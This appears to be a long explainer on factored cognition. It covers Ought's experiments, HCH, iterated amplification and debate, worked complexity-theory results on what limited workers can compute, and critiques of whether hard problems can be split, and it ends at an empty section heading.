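# Factored cognition: whether people or models with limited attention can solve hard problems and answer questions about books none of them has read

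## What factored cognition is, and why unread books test it

Factored cognition is the idea that a group can solve a hard intellectual task by splitting it into many small, mostly independent subtasks, each done by a person or AI model that knows little about the rest. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, made it its main project in 2018. *Factored Cognition*, the project's home page, describes the aim as solving difficult problems with contributions from individuals "who don't know the big picture". AI safety researchers care whether this works because people may have to supervise AI systems whose work is too large or difficult for any one person to check. In notes to a published talk transcript (Ought, 2018), Ought's founder Andreas Stuhlmüller stressed that the term refers to an open research question, not a method for making AI safe. He thought the answer would also matter outside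 AI safety, for instance to anyone building tools for delegating thinking to other people.

A worker here is one person, or one run of a model, doing a single subtask. A decomposition is a particular way of splitting a task into subtasks and combining their answers. The textbook chapter *Task Decomposition* gives a simple example: summarise each chapter of a book, then combine those summaries into a summary of the whole book. Splitting the same task by character or by decade would be a different decomposition and might produce a different summary.

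Two limits make the problem hard. The context limit is the most material a worker can take in during a subtask, and it may be set by time, a character count or the size of a model's input. The bandwidth limit caps how much text may pass into or out of a subtask. Ought used both in its early trials. Its December *Progress update* (2018) mentions settings of 90 seconds per subtask and 400 characters of reading and writing. By then its staff preferred the character limit, because the time limit made people frantic. The context and bandwidth limits can differ in size. For example, a worker may have ten pages to read but only one sentence to report on them.

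Factored cognition differs from the usual division of labour in that workers can't build up knowledge of the task over time. An ordinary team deciding how to invest $100,000 so as to do the most good would spend weeks reading, arguing and ringing up experts, and each member would learn a good deal that nobody wrote down. In Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks*, each worker has about 15 minutes and never returns. All the workers mean well and have the same background knowledge, deliberate simplifications that set aside the problems of incentives and differing talent. Each worker can then be treated as a function H that takes in text and returns text, with no memory of earlier calls. The remaining question is whether some algorithm, given a task and a budget of *n* calls to H, can produce answers that keep improving as *n* grows, past anything H could manage alone. A typical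 call might ask H to read three sentences and say whether the first two imply the third, or to find one way in which the first step of a plan could go wrong, which H can do without knowing whose plan it is.

Under these rules, any hunch a worker doesn't write down is lost. Having one person break up a problem and solve every part is therefore not a fair test, because that person carries an understanding of the whole from each part to the next. Ought's *Progress update* (July 2018) reports that Ought's tests until then had been of this kind, and describes plans for new ones with about five people to find out how much harder true isolation makes the work. Isolation also hides mistakes. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* raises the concern that every worker might act sensibly on what they see while the computation as a whole goes wrong, with nobody in a position to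 notice.

If workers can send only short messages, they can't ask why the protagonist crashed the car in book X, because the book won't fit into the message. Ought's solution is the pointer, a short label that stands for a longer text and that a worker can open or pass on unread. The first worker might receive "Summarise the book #1", open #1, and find a few sentences and another label, #2, for the rest. With pointers, such a group can in principle run any computer program, but whether its members can work out which program to run, 15 minutes at a time, is a separate question.

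### HCH and iterated amplification

A person with 15 minutes and a computer will almost certainly fail to answer a question about a branch of physics they have never heard of. They would do a lot better if they could hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes but works so fast that the answers seem to come back at once. Each copy could then have 100 assistants as well, and each of those assistants 100 of their own.

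With no limit on the number of copies, this process is called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described it as one model of a good answer to a question: what a person would say if they could ask copies of themselves subquestions, and those copies could do the same. Paul Christiano, who named the process in *Humans Consulting HCH*, thought it was the best precise model he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", but also a pretty problematic one.

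Ought's taxonomy gives the example of a top-level worker who is asked "What is 351 × 5019?" She asks one copy of herself for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700. She asks another for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. She asks a third to add those two numbers to 5019, and replies 1,761,669. Each copy saw only its own calculation and could have split it further. The top worker did almost no arithmetic, but she had to choose a correct way to split the problem. If she had chosen badly, the answer would have been wrong even if the copies had made no mistakes.

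Nobody could build much of this tree out of real people. If each person has 100 assistants, the third level down has a million workers. At 15 minutes each, they would spend 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work, on one question. Iterated amplification is Christiano's proposal for getting the benefit of the tree without that much human labor. It trains a model to imitate a person who has the model's help, then repeats the process with the improved model.

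*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) for the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model M. The first model, M₀, is untrained and gives no useful help, so Amp(M₀) amounts to the person working alone. M₁ is trained to give the same answers as Amp(M₀). The person then answers harder questions, calling on M₁ as often as they like. If the training went well, each call is as good as 15 minutes of a person's time, so Amp(M₁) performs like the person with many assistants. M₂ is trained to imitate Amp(M₁), M₃ then imitates a person whose assistants have assistants, and so on. Each round adds a level to the imagined tree, while the real person only ever consults one fast model. With perfect imitation, the answers would approach those of HCH.

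Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed this approach in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. They reported that it worked in algorithmic environments, which are very different from questions about novels.

Such a method is needed because the simpler ones have weaknesses. Developers could train a model on examples of good solutions, but people have to write the examples, and they can't write better ones than they can think of. Or developers could reward a model for solutions that look good to a human judge, but when the work is beyond the judge's understanding, those solutions may not be good. This difficulty is usually called *scalable oversight*, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at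 most of the skills a task calls for. Iterated amplification would get around it by having people supervise small steps that they can understand. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a chapter of a 2022 tutorial, says that if a language model works through a decomposition that people understand, they can supervise its reasoning as it goes and not only its final result.

All of this depends on whether the tasks can be split. If a person with 100 helpers does no better than the same person alone, M₂ will be no more capable than M₁, and progress stops at what one person can do in 15 minutes. A separate problem is that the training step has to copy the assisted person faithfully. Stuhlmüller said in 2018 that in rich domains this would take much better machine learning than existed then, and that some domains would almost certainly resist it.

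### Producing an answer and checking one

So far the workers have been producing answers, which is factored generation. In factored evaluation, they divide up the job of checking an answer or argument that somebody else produced.

Ought became interested in checking experts' arguments because the people who know the most can't always be trusted. *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a 2019 Ought talk, gives the example of someone with a question about a medical procedure. Doctors and people who have had the procedure know things that would help, but the asker can't be sure that any of them has the asker's interests at heart. Stuhlmüller therefore supposed that the experts care only about the score they get for their answers, which might be money for a human expert and would be the reward signal for a model in training. The asker then has to score answers on a subject they don't understand.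 A group of limited workers would solve this problem if they could check an expert's argument piece by piece.

Checking an answer may well be easier than producing one. To explain why a character in a novel acts as she does, workers have to find the few pages that matter among hundreds. If an expert who has read the novel quotes those pages, the workers need only decide whether the quotations support the explanation. But they then depend on the expert's choice of quotations, and the expert may have left out a passage that would have changed their minds. Success at one task is therefore weak evidence of success at the other.

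### Why a book that nobody in the group has read

Ought's *A set of tasks for evaluating scalable problem solving* lists questions about books, such as "Why didn't Harry kiss Sally?", first among its tests. These questions are meant to show whether a group can reason with a body of knowledge too large for any member to take in.

A book makes a good test because the text contains all the information needed, so missing facts can't explain a group's failure. Anyone who reads the novel can also check the answer about Harry and Sally. By contrast, Ought concedes that a person can't look at two proposed solutions to a task as complex as investing $100,000 and decide which is better. An ordinary reader answers the question about Harry from an impression built up over several hundred pages, and might struggle to say where it came from. A worker who has read only ten pages has no such impression,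 so any understanding the group shows must have passed through its written messages.

This last advantage disappears if the book is famous or was in a model's training data, because then the workers can answer from memory. Even with an obscure book, they may guess well, because people know how love stories tend to go. A careful experimenter would measure how often workers get the right answer without any text, and count only what the group achieves beyond that.

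Ought also had a harder test in mind. Participants would have to solve an exercise from deep inside a mathematics textbook, ideally the hardest one, with little time each and without having read the book. One of Ought's milder examples is "Show that there are no wffs of length 6", where a wff, or well-formed formula, is a string of symbols that obeys the grammar of a formal logic. A student who reaches such a problem has normally solved dozens of easier ones and picked up concepts and rules of thumb on the way. No worker has time for that practice, so the group must do without the skill it builds, whereas questions about a novel mostly require finding and connecting things the author wrote down.

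Stuhlmüller said he wasn't entirely sure how a group could manage this. He tentatively suggested translating the relevant parts of the textbook into explicit structures of meaning, linked by pointers, so that workers could ask whether one proposition implies another without understanding either. He granted that this resembles the rule-based AI of earlier decades, which failed. He hoped to do better because a trained model would later replace the enormous computation, so nobody would have to run it in full.

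Success on this test would be impressive, but failure by a few dozen volunteers would prove rather little, since a solution might need far more steps than they could take. Ought expected to rely on automation and the reuse of stored answers to reach trees of the necessary size.

### A novel in thirty pieces

Clara, a widow, narrates an invented 300-page novel. She looks back on her marriage to Edmund, and near the end she refuses to sell their house. Thirty workers each read a different ten-page chunk, numbered 1 to 30 in page order. A top-level worker then answers a question about the novel using only their thirty reports. How well the group does will depend a great deal on what the question requires from the text.

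**Some questions ask for a fact stated in one place.** Suppose the question is where Edmund was born, and page 142 says he was born in Hull. The worker with chunk 15 reports this, the other 29 report nothing, and the top worker has an easy job. Problems usually come from where the text is cut. If the text last names Edmund on page 140 and page 142 says only that "he" was born in Hull, the name may be in chunk 14 and the town in chunk 15. The worker with chunk 15 can then report only that some man was born in Hull. Overlapping the chunks by a page or two would fix this.

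Some questions require a count across the whole book, such as how many letters Clara gets from her brother. Each worker reports a number and the top worker adds them up. Thirty small numbers fit easily into 400 characters, but the total may include duplicates. If a letter arrives on page 60 and Clara is still reading it on page 61, the two workers assigned those pages will both count it, and a third may count it again when she finds it in a drawer on page 200. To catch the duplicates, workers would have to describe each letter by its date and contents, and thirty of those reports won't fit into 400 characters. The group then needs a middle layer of workers to merge the descriptions, and information can be lost in each merge.

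**A link between distant passages.** Suppose the question is why Clara refuses to sell the house on page 280. On page 35 her brother buries a tin box under the pear tree, and on page 278 the buyer mentions that he plans to dig up the garden for a pond. A reader of the whole book easily connects the two. In the group, the worker with chunk 28 can report the refusal but might leave out the pond. The worker with chunk 4 has read about a boy and a box, sees no connection to selling a house, and reasonably reports nothing. The group needs both the pond and the box to answer the question, but each detail looks trivial to the only worker who can see it.

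A second round of questions would help if the first report mentions the pond, because the top worker could then ask all thirty whether anything happened in the garden. Otherwise, the group could show every pair of chunks to someone with time to read twenty pages. Thirty chunks make 435 pairs, which is tedious but possible. If the answer depended on three distant passages, the group would need to check 4,060 triples.

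Some questions depend on a pattern across the whole book, such as whether Edmund is really as generous as his wife Clara, the narrator, says. Suppose she praises him in twenty of the thirty chunks, but someone reading the whole book would gradually notice that his gifts always come shortly before he asks her for money. The author means the praise ironically, even if Clara doesn't. Twenty workers truthfully report that the narrator admires her husband, but their reports omit the reason to doubt her praise, so the top worker concludes that the marriage was happy. The top worker might become suspicious if a dozen workers each mentioned that a gift seemed oddly timed. But those workers would have to mention doubts that their own ten pages barely justify, and have room for them in their reports.

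Questions about absence are easier when they name what is missing. If the question is "Does Clara mention her daughter after page 90?", the 21 workers with chunks 10 to 30 each say no, and the count of mentions comes to zero. "What does Clara avoid talking about?" is harder because the workers may find nothing to report. Most of a novel's characters are missing from any given ten pages, so no worker has reason to find one particular absence strange.

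The same question can be of different kinds depending on the book. Answering "Why didn't Harry kiss Sally?" takes a single fact if the author wrote on some page that Harry was afraid of her father. It takes a link between distant passages if the reason is a promise he made two hundred pages earlier. If the reason is that Harry never does what he wants, and the book takes its whole length to show this, no worker can point to a single page that contains the answer.

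## What limited workers can compute in principle

Clara's novel is a hard case partly because nobody can say exactly what it means to understand it. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or communication a problem needs, deals with problems that have exact definitions. For those problems, researchers can prove what a group of limited workers could compute if everyone followed instructions perfectly. Such a group could compute almost anything a computer can, although most of the proofs put no limit on the number of workers.

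### Evaluating a formula one variable at a time

Seven workers can decide whether the statement "for every x there is a y such that x and y differ" is true, where x and y can each be true or false. Because the statement begins "for every x", the top worker gives the rest of it to two copies of herself, one with x set to true and the other with x set to false, and answers yes only if both do. Each copy now has a statement that begins "there is a y", so she asks two assistants, one with y set to true and the other with y set to false, and answers yes if at least one does. The assistants have no variables left and only have to check whether two given values, such as true and false, differ. The top worker therefore answers yes. If the statement instead begins "there is a y such that for every x", the same procedure with the same seven workers gives the answer no.

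Logicians call this a quantified Boolean formula. Each extra variable adds a level to the tree and doubles the number of workers at the bottom, so a formula with 20 variables needs about two million workers, and one with 100 variables needs more than 10³⁰. Even then, no worker has to read more than one formula or deal with more than one variable.

Evaluating formulas like these is the standard example of a problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the length n of the problem, like n² or n³. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, while the exponential 2ⁿ has 31 digits. A computer can quickly translate any problem in PSPACE into a quantified formula, so a tree of workers that can evaluate these formulas can solve the whole class, which includes working out who wins a game of Go with a limit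 on the number of turns.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) connected PSPACE with amplification and with the paper's own proposal, debate. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge who knows less than they do. In the debate version of the formula, one debater picks a value for each variable that follows "there is", and the opponent picks a value for each that follows "for every". The judge then evaluates what remains. With 100 variables this takes 100 moves, because the debate follows a single path down the tree. The path is good evidence about the rest of the tree only if both debaters play perfectly.

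Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes to show how a judge can settle a claim about a huge collection. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and her opponent Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks a wrong count, and after about 20 rounds only one number is left. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues also considered a judge who can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of a hundred. In theory this limit doesn't weaken the judge, but they thought it might lead real people to make more mistakes.

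In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose that answering a question takes a circuit of a million logic gates, each of which combines two true-or-false values into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate that he thinks is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob chose, then three more for that gate's output and its two inputs. In general, the judge reads about log₂ of the number of gates, plus three bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. Only the judge's work is reduced, since Alice still has to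 compute and write out a million values.

### Longer computations and pointers

The tree for a quantified formula has one level per variable, and far deeper trees can do more. Hubinger (2020), in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, proved that HCH can solve every problem in EXP even without pointers, when its members exchange only polynomial-length messages. EXP is the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time, and researchers widely believe it is larger than PSPACE.

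In the proof, workers imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules. After 2¹⁰⁰ steps the tape may be much too long to put in a message, so the workers never write it out. Instead they ask questions like "What symbol is three cells to the left of the head after step 5,000?" The answer depends on only a few facts about the machine after step 4,999. The worker asks for those facts, which depend in turn on a few facts about step 4,998, and so on back to step 0, where everyone knows what the tape looks like. The questions stay short because even a step number as large as 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits.

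A question about the machine at one step leads to three questions about the step before, and the number of calls at least doubles with each step back. Without reusing answers, a group would need something like 10³⁰ calls for a computation of just 100 steps. Only about 10,000 of those questions are different, however, so a group that stored and reused its answers could finish with about 10,000 calls.

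Pointers let the group do jobs that would otherwise be impossible, such as Ought's example of sorting a list of a million items. With pointers, the tape of a Turing machine becomes a chain of labels. A worker might read that the machine is in state B, the current symbol is 1, everything to the left is #1 and everything to the right is #2. Under the machine's rules, she has to write 0, move left and switch to state C. She opens #1 and finds one symbol and a label, #3, for the rest. She then makes a new label, #4, for her 0 followed by #2, and hands on state C, the symbol she found, #3 and #4. This takes her a minute, however long the tape is. HCH with pointers can therefore solve every problem in R, the class of all yes-or-no problems that some program can settle in a finite time.

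The following table treats a worker as a program that runs in polynomial time.

| Arrangement | Problems within reach | What the proof leaves unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| One worker answers | P: solvable in polynomial time | Nothing |
| One worker checks a proposed answer | NP: checkable in polynomial time | The ability of whoever proposes the answer |
| Debate, or a tree of polynomial depth | PSPACE | The debaters' ability, or the number of workers |
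| A deeper tree with short messages | EXP | The number of workers and levels |
| A tree with pointers | R | The number of workers and levels, and the length of the stored text |

### A programming language from two examples

In 2018 Ought tried out this universality on a small scale with Affable, a program its engineer Derek Elkins had written for answering questions recursively. Affable stores what people do and repeats it when the same situation recurs. Pointers hide whatever a worker hasn't opened, so one stored action can cover many cases.

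Elkins used the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language in which everything is a function. For example, λx.x is the function that returns its input. He first asked Affable to evaluate (λx.x)(λy.y), which applies this function to a copy of itself and gives λy.y. He supplied by hand the small steps of a standard evaluation method, the CEK machine. He then did the same for (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), which applies a function that returns the first of its two inputs and gives λw.w. Evaluating this expression also requires looking past the value of y to find the value of x. After these two questions, Affable could evaluate every later expression without human help, including ones that raise one number to the power of another and ones that run forever. Elkins confirmed this by reading the stored actions as program code.

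Two examples can be enough because an evaluator has only a few kinds of step. For instance, if an expression consists of a function and its input, the worker always evaluates the function first. Once a person has handled each kind of step, a longer expression only requires repeating them. But Elkins knew the CEK machine before he started, so the demonstration is evidence that small steps can carry out a known method, and nobody has a comparable set of rules for explaining why Clara won't sell her house.

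### How much context recursion saves

Mathematics similar to that used for Turing machines and lambda terms also applies to language models. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) studied a model with two special commands. "Call" stores the current text and starts the model afresh on a subtask. "Return" ends the subtask and passes back only its answer. The model reads only the text it is working on, and the length of the longest such text is its local space, S.

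Their main theorem is that if S is at least as large as the input, such a model can solve any problem that takes up to 2^O(S) steps while reading only O(S) tokens at a time. Here O(S) means "at most some fixed multiple of S". In symbols, with n for the length of the input,

TIME(2^O(S(n))) ⊆ RM(O(S(n)), ∞, ∞),

where RM stands for "recursive model" and the two infinity signs mean that neither the depth of the calls nor the total amount of text has a limit.

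In the more explicit form of the result, each text holds the input plus enough room to identify the step and tape position the question is about. For a computation of a billion steps, a step number takes 30 binary digits. A model that reasoned in one growing text would need far more room. For the hardest problems that take this many steps, the bounds that Yang and colleagues cite put its context between about 30,000 and a billion tokens, ignoring constant factors.

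With a fixed number of levels, the model can solve only problems that fit into memory of about size S. It could solve the same problems in a single text by replacing old notes with summaries. If S is polynomial in the length of the input, a fixed number of levels limits the model to PSPACE, while unrestricted depth extends its reach to EXP. Thirty readers under one top worker form a very shallow tree, with only two levels. Yang and colleagues also proved that more elaborate ways of controlling the calls give no further advantage in principle.

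The theorem is of limited help with books because it requires S to be at least as large as the input. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion can't make a call's text shorter than the material the call must read. When the answer is somewhere in a long document, recursion helps only if the model has the right passage in its context or has some other way of fetching it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a novel too long for the context unless the system adds something like pointers.

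The other assumptions are demanding too. The depth of the calls may have to grow exponentially. The same subtask may come up repeatedly, and the basic model doesn't store earlier answers. The proof is about a simplified Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, with weights that make it carry out every step correctly. Such weights exist, but training may not find them.

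### Two readers with half a novel each

Suppose Ann has read pages 1 to 150 of a novel and Ben has read pages 151 to 300. They want to know whether any name occurs in both halves. Computer scientists call this problem set disjointness, and *The Story of Set Disjointness* (Chattopadhyay and Pitassi, 2010) surveys the work on it. If there are n possible names, Ann could send Ben n bits, one for each name, to tell him whether it occurs in her half. In the worst case, they can't do much better.

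To see why, suppose Ben's half contains exactly the names that Ann's half lacks, so no name occurs in both. With n possible names, there are 2ⁿ such cases, one for each set of names Ann might have. Suppose two of these cases produced the same conversation. Each person's messages depend only on their own names and the messages so far, so the conversation and the answer would stay the same if Ann had her names from one case and Ben had his from the other. But at least one of the two ways to mix the cases puts a name in both halves, which makes that answer wrong. Each of the 2ⁿ cases therefore needs a different conversation, and that takes at least n bits. With 1,000 possible names, Ann and Ben may have to exchange 1,000 bits.

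This argument assumes that they must always be right. For some questions, allowing a small chance of error greatly reduces the communication needed. Suppose Ann and Ben want to know whether their halves contain exactly the same names. They toss coins to select names from the list, and each says whether their half contains an odd or even number of the selected names. If their halves differ, their answers disagree half the time. After 20 rounds, the chance that they have missed a difference is about one in a million. For set disjointness, however, the exchange must still grow in proportion to n even when the readers may use randomness and sometimes be wrong. This is the main theorem in *Set Disjointness*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Waterloo.

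For names in a real novel, the limit isn't too serious. Sixty names of eight letters each come to 480 characters, slightly more than one message in Ought's trials allowed, and the group could spread them over two messages. Clara's tin box is a harder case, because the worker who reads about it doesn't know that it will matter. The list would have to include everything on those ten pages that might matter, and it could be nearly as long as the pages themselves.

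Showing every pair of chunks to a worker avoids this problem, because nobody has to decide in advance what to list. At 20 pages per pair, the 435 pairs total 8,700 pages, 29 times the length of the novel. If a page takes two minutes, the group spends 290 hours on a book that one person could read in ten. Checking all 4,060 triples would take 4,060 hours.

### Small notes and repeated passes

The group might instead read the book in order, with each worker adding to a note and handing it to the next. Computer scientists call this a streaming algorithm. When the note reaches page 151, it holds everything the remaining readers will know about the first half. If they have to find names that occur in both halves, the note must be able to hold about n bits. In general, according to lecture slides from MIT, passing an s-bit note along a line of t readers takes s(t − 1) bits of communication. So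 if a problem needs L bits of communication among thirty readers, the note must hold at least L/29 bits.

The note can be smaller if workers go through the book several times. Over ten passes, it crosses between the two halves 19 times, ten times in the middle of the book and nine times on the way back to the start. With 1,000 possible names, it needs room for at least 53 bits, compared with 1,000 for a single pass.

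If workers can look anywhere in the book at any time, the note needs only three possible values. The workers go down the list of names and look up each one in both halves, which takes up to 2,000 lookups. The note is always "nothing found yet", "nothing found yet, but the current name is in the first half" or "found".

David Barrington proved in 1986 that a note with only five possible values is enough to compute any function that has a shallow formula, which means one whose levels of nested "and", "or" and "not" grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of inputs. Majority votes are an example, so five values are enough to find out whether most of thirty workers answered yes. Keeping a running count would take 31 values, and researchers had conjectured that no fixed number would be enough for votes of every size.

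His method can be pictured with five cups and a ball under the first one. The note records which cup the ball is under. Each worker looks up one fact and rearranges the cups in one of two ways, depending on whether the fact is true. At the end, the ball should be back in first place if the formula is false and somewhere else if it is true. To compute "A and B", the workers do a rearrangement P, then another rearrangement Q, then undo P, then undo Q. They skip the steps involving P if A is false, and the steps involving Q if B is false. If only one of the two is true, the remaining steps cancel out, and if neither is true, the cups never move. If both are true, the steps don't cancel out, because P and Q give different results in different orders, and the ball ends up in a new place. "Not" needs no extra lookups, and "or" can be built from "and" and "not".

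With five cups, the workers can choose P and Q so that the result is a rearrangement of the same type, which can then serve as P or Q one level up. With four or fewer cups, the method fails once there are enough levels. Each level uses four copies of the programs below it, so a formula ten levels deep can take about a million lookups.

But the theorem doesn't much help anyone supervise the reasoning. A worker who receives a note with "4" on it can't tell how the vote is going or whether an earlier worker made a mistake. Somebody must also first reduce the question to a formula about yes-or-no facts, which is most of the work of answering a question about a novel.

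### Errors in long chains

To be useful, a note must be correct as well as clear. Suppose a task takes a chain of 100 steps, workers get each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance that the whole chain is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about one in 23,000. Ought's taxonomy also notes that the more calls a group makes to its workers, the more likely it is that one of them fails, so the group has to become more reliable as it becomes more capable.

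Taking the majority answer from three workers at each step can make the process much more reliable. If each worker is right 99% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.99³ = 0.970299, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.029403. The majority is therefore right 99.97% of the time, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises to about 97%. This takes 300 calls instead of 100. Over 10,000 steps, three workers per step would succeed only 5% of the time, but five per step would succeed about 91% of the time.

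Voting works less well when the steps are hard. If workers are right 90% of the time, taking a majority of three votes at each step still gives only a 6% chance of getting all 100 steps right. On a yes-or-no question that workers get right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right just 35% of the time, which is worse than asking one worker. Voting also requires answers that can be compared. Three workers can vote on where Edmund was born, but their summaries of a chapter will almost never match word for word.

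All these figures hold only if the workers make their mistakes independently. Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from steps where something, such as an ambiguous instruction, misleads all three workers in the same way. A vote can't fix those steps, and the chance of finishing the chain correctly falls from 97% to about 60%. If every error is of this kind, the chance is 37% again, and the extra 200 calls make no difference. Copies of one model are likely to share many mistakes because they have the same training. People share mistakes too, and three careful readers given the same ten pages of Clara praising her husband may all believe her. Using different models or varying the wording of the question helps only to the extent that the workers then make mistakes on different steps.

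Recursion somewhat limits the damage from mistakes. As Yang and colleagues point out, a model that returns only its answer from a subtask discards the reasoning behind it, so a mistake in that reasoning can affect other subtasks only if it changes the answer. Recursion does not protect in this way against a bad split at the top of the tree.

### Finding a decomposition and paying for it

The positive results show that for every problem in some class, some instructions would let limited workers solve it. They don't give the workers a way to find those instructions. In the PSPACE theorem of Irving and colleagues, for example, the mathematician chooses a suitable judge separately for each problem.

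The existence of a decomposition for a single question means almost nothing, because the instructions can contain the answer. They could have the top worker reply "because of the tin box under the pear tree", which would be correct even though no worker had opened the novel. A claim about decomposition is interesting only when one set of instructions has to work for many questions whose answers its author didn't know.

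Instructions that let limited workers solve a problem may still be too inefficient to use. A group could search for a proof of a mathematical conjecture by giving every possible string of 1,000 characters to a different worker, who checks whether it is a valid proof. If a proof of that length exists, one of them will find it. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, this would take about 10^1477 workers. The method meets the definition of factored cognition, and no worker needs to know how to come up with a proof.

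Complexity classes are only a rough guide to what people can do, because they describe how the resources needed grow as problems get larger. A person can solve a logic puzzle with ten clauses, even though puzzles of that type are among the hardest in NP, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is a problem in P. A result about polynomial-time workers may therefore hold for every problem size without showing what someone can do in 15 minutes.

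The original debate scheme assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced schemes in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. This makes the honest debater's task feasible in theory, at least for questions that a computation of reasonable length can answer.

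The proofs about amplification and debate concern perfectly trained models. If such a model would solve problems that no physical machine can solve in a reasonable time, no real model will match it. A safety argument that relies on perfect training then doesn't automatically apply to the model developers get, and they would need one that also covers imperfect models.

Irving and colleagues were unsure how far the mathematics carries over to ordinary judgment. One debater can summarise a body of evidence, and the other can challenge any part of the summary until they are arguing about a single point. They thought this worked perfectly when the evidence combines by a simple operation such as addition, as counts of primes do, but that it might fail in other cases. The case against Edmund can't be summed like this, because it lies in the timing of his gifts and not in any single gift.

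## Arguments that some problems cannot be split

The proofs show that limited workers can carry out almost any method once someone has written it down in small steps. Critics of factored cognition mostly accept this, but they doubt that such workers could do the thinking needed to find a method. Such an argument might show that a problem cannot be split at all, that splitting it is possible but takes a lot of work, or only that a good way to split it is hard to find. The amount of work matters least for iterated amplification, because each successful round of training replaces a large tree of workers with one fast model.

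### Learning a subject takes longer than fifteen minutes

In Scott Alexander's short story *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), an alchemist asks a soldier why a thousand-page book can't turn a soldier into an architect. The soldier could carry the book while he builds, but he wouldn't know what to consider when building a wall, so he would have to search the whole book each time. He also knows Caesar's histories almost by heart, but he is nowhere near as good a general as Caesar.

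The alchemist then calculates how much research can accumulate if people study for 70 years, learn ten times as fast as their predecessors discovered things, and can't add anything new until they have learned everything already known. The first master does 70 years of research. The second spends 7 years learning it and 63 on new work, for a total of 133. The third needs 13.3 years to catch up and has 56.7 left, which brings the total to about 190. (The story gives 200 because of a subtraction error.) After *n* generations the total is 700 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) years, so it never reaches 700. The fiftieth alchemist has about five months left for new work, and the hundredth has about a day.

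The same calculation works for any length of career. If each worker has time T and learns r times as fast as others discover, the ceiling is r × T, however many workers there are. With 15 minutes each and r = 10, an endless line of workers would never get past 150 minutes' worth of thought. With 40 hours each, they could approach 400 hours' worth. Better notes raise the ceiling by increasing r. In the story, editors who make the textbooks twice as fast to learn from would double the ceiling to 1,400 years, but they can only rewrite what they have had time to understand.

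Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, put a similar objection to Christiano in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagined copies of a bright person who starts with only arithmetic, works for a single day, and can get as far as algebra in that time. He asked how a group of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. Yudkowsky assumed that the inventor has to understand calculus, which nobody in the group has time to learn. He didn't think a metaphor could replace that understanding, and he thought people without calculus would be very unlikely to come up with a good enough one. He concluded that either the group never makes the invention, or its members are carrying out the steps of some intelligent program that none of them understands, like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing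 machine.

Yudkowsky considered the second outcome as much of a problem as the first. Iterated amplification is supposed to be safe partly because the people in the tree mean well. If they can't follow what the whole tree is doing, they can't tell whether it is using the new method for good or harm, and their good intentions have no effect on the result.

The best reply is that nobody needs to hold the whole subject in their head. The alchemist says this when the soldier protests that architecture doesn't work as the arithmetic assumes. One architect can work on walls while another works on windows, and people can make discoveries in the field without mastering all of it. The ceiling applies only to an art so unified that a student must know all of it to know any of it. Christiano argued that workers can divide up even a single theory. One worker handles constraint A, another handles constraint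 B, and a third uses pointers to reason about "the theory that satisfies A and B". He thought this would work for anything people can write down formally, including calculus, because intuition mostly helps mathematicians get faster to results they could also reach through formal steps.

This answers only part of Yudkowsky's question. A worker with a table of rules can find that the derivative of x³ is 3x² without knowing what a derivative is. But Yudkowsky asked about inventing a method, and there is no table of rules for that. Christiano would presumably split up the work of inventing too. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, Christiano pointed out that research involves trying several approaches, testing each against many constraints and comparing hypotheses with many observations. He said different people can do these things, though with some waste.

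In the same discussion, Christiano asked a sceptical commenter whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, really couldn't match one scientist working for a year. The commenter thought they probably could, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even though the ten-minute shifts would add up to more than 40,000 working weeks. The two mainly disagreed about how short a shift can get before the workers spend all of it catching up.

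The learning-time argument therefore rules out splitting only for subjects in which nobody can contribute anything before learning everything. Neither Hessian-free optimization nor most science is obviously like that. For other subjects, the argument shows that splitting creates extra work, which increases as shifts get shorter. Christiano suggested finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and trying them.

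### Insights that the thinker can't explain

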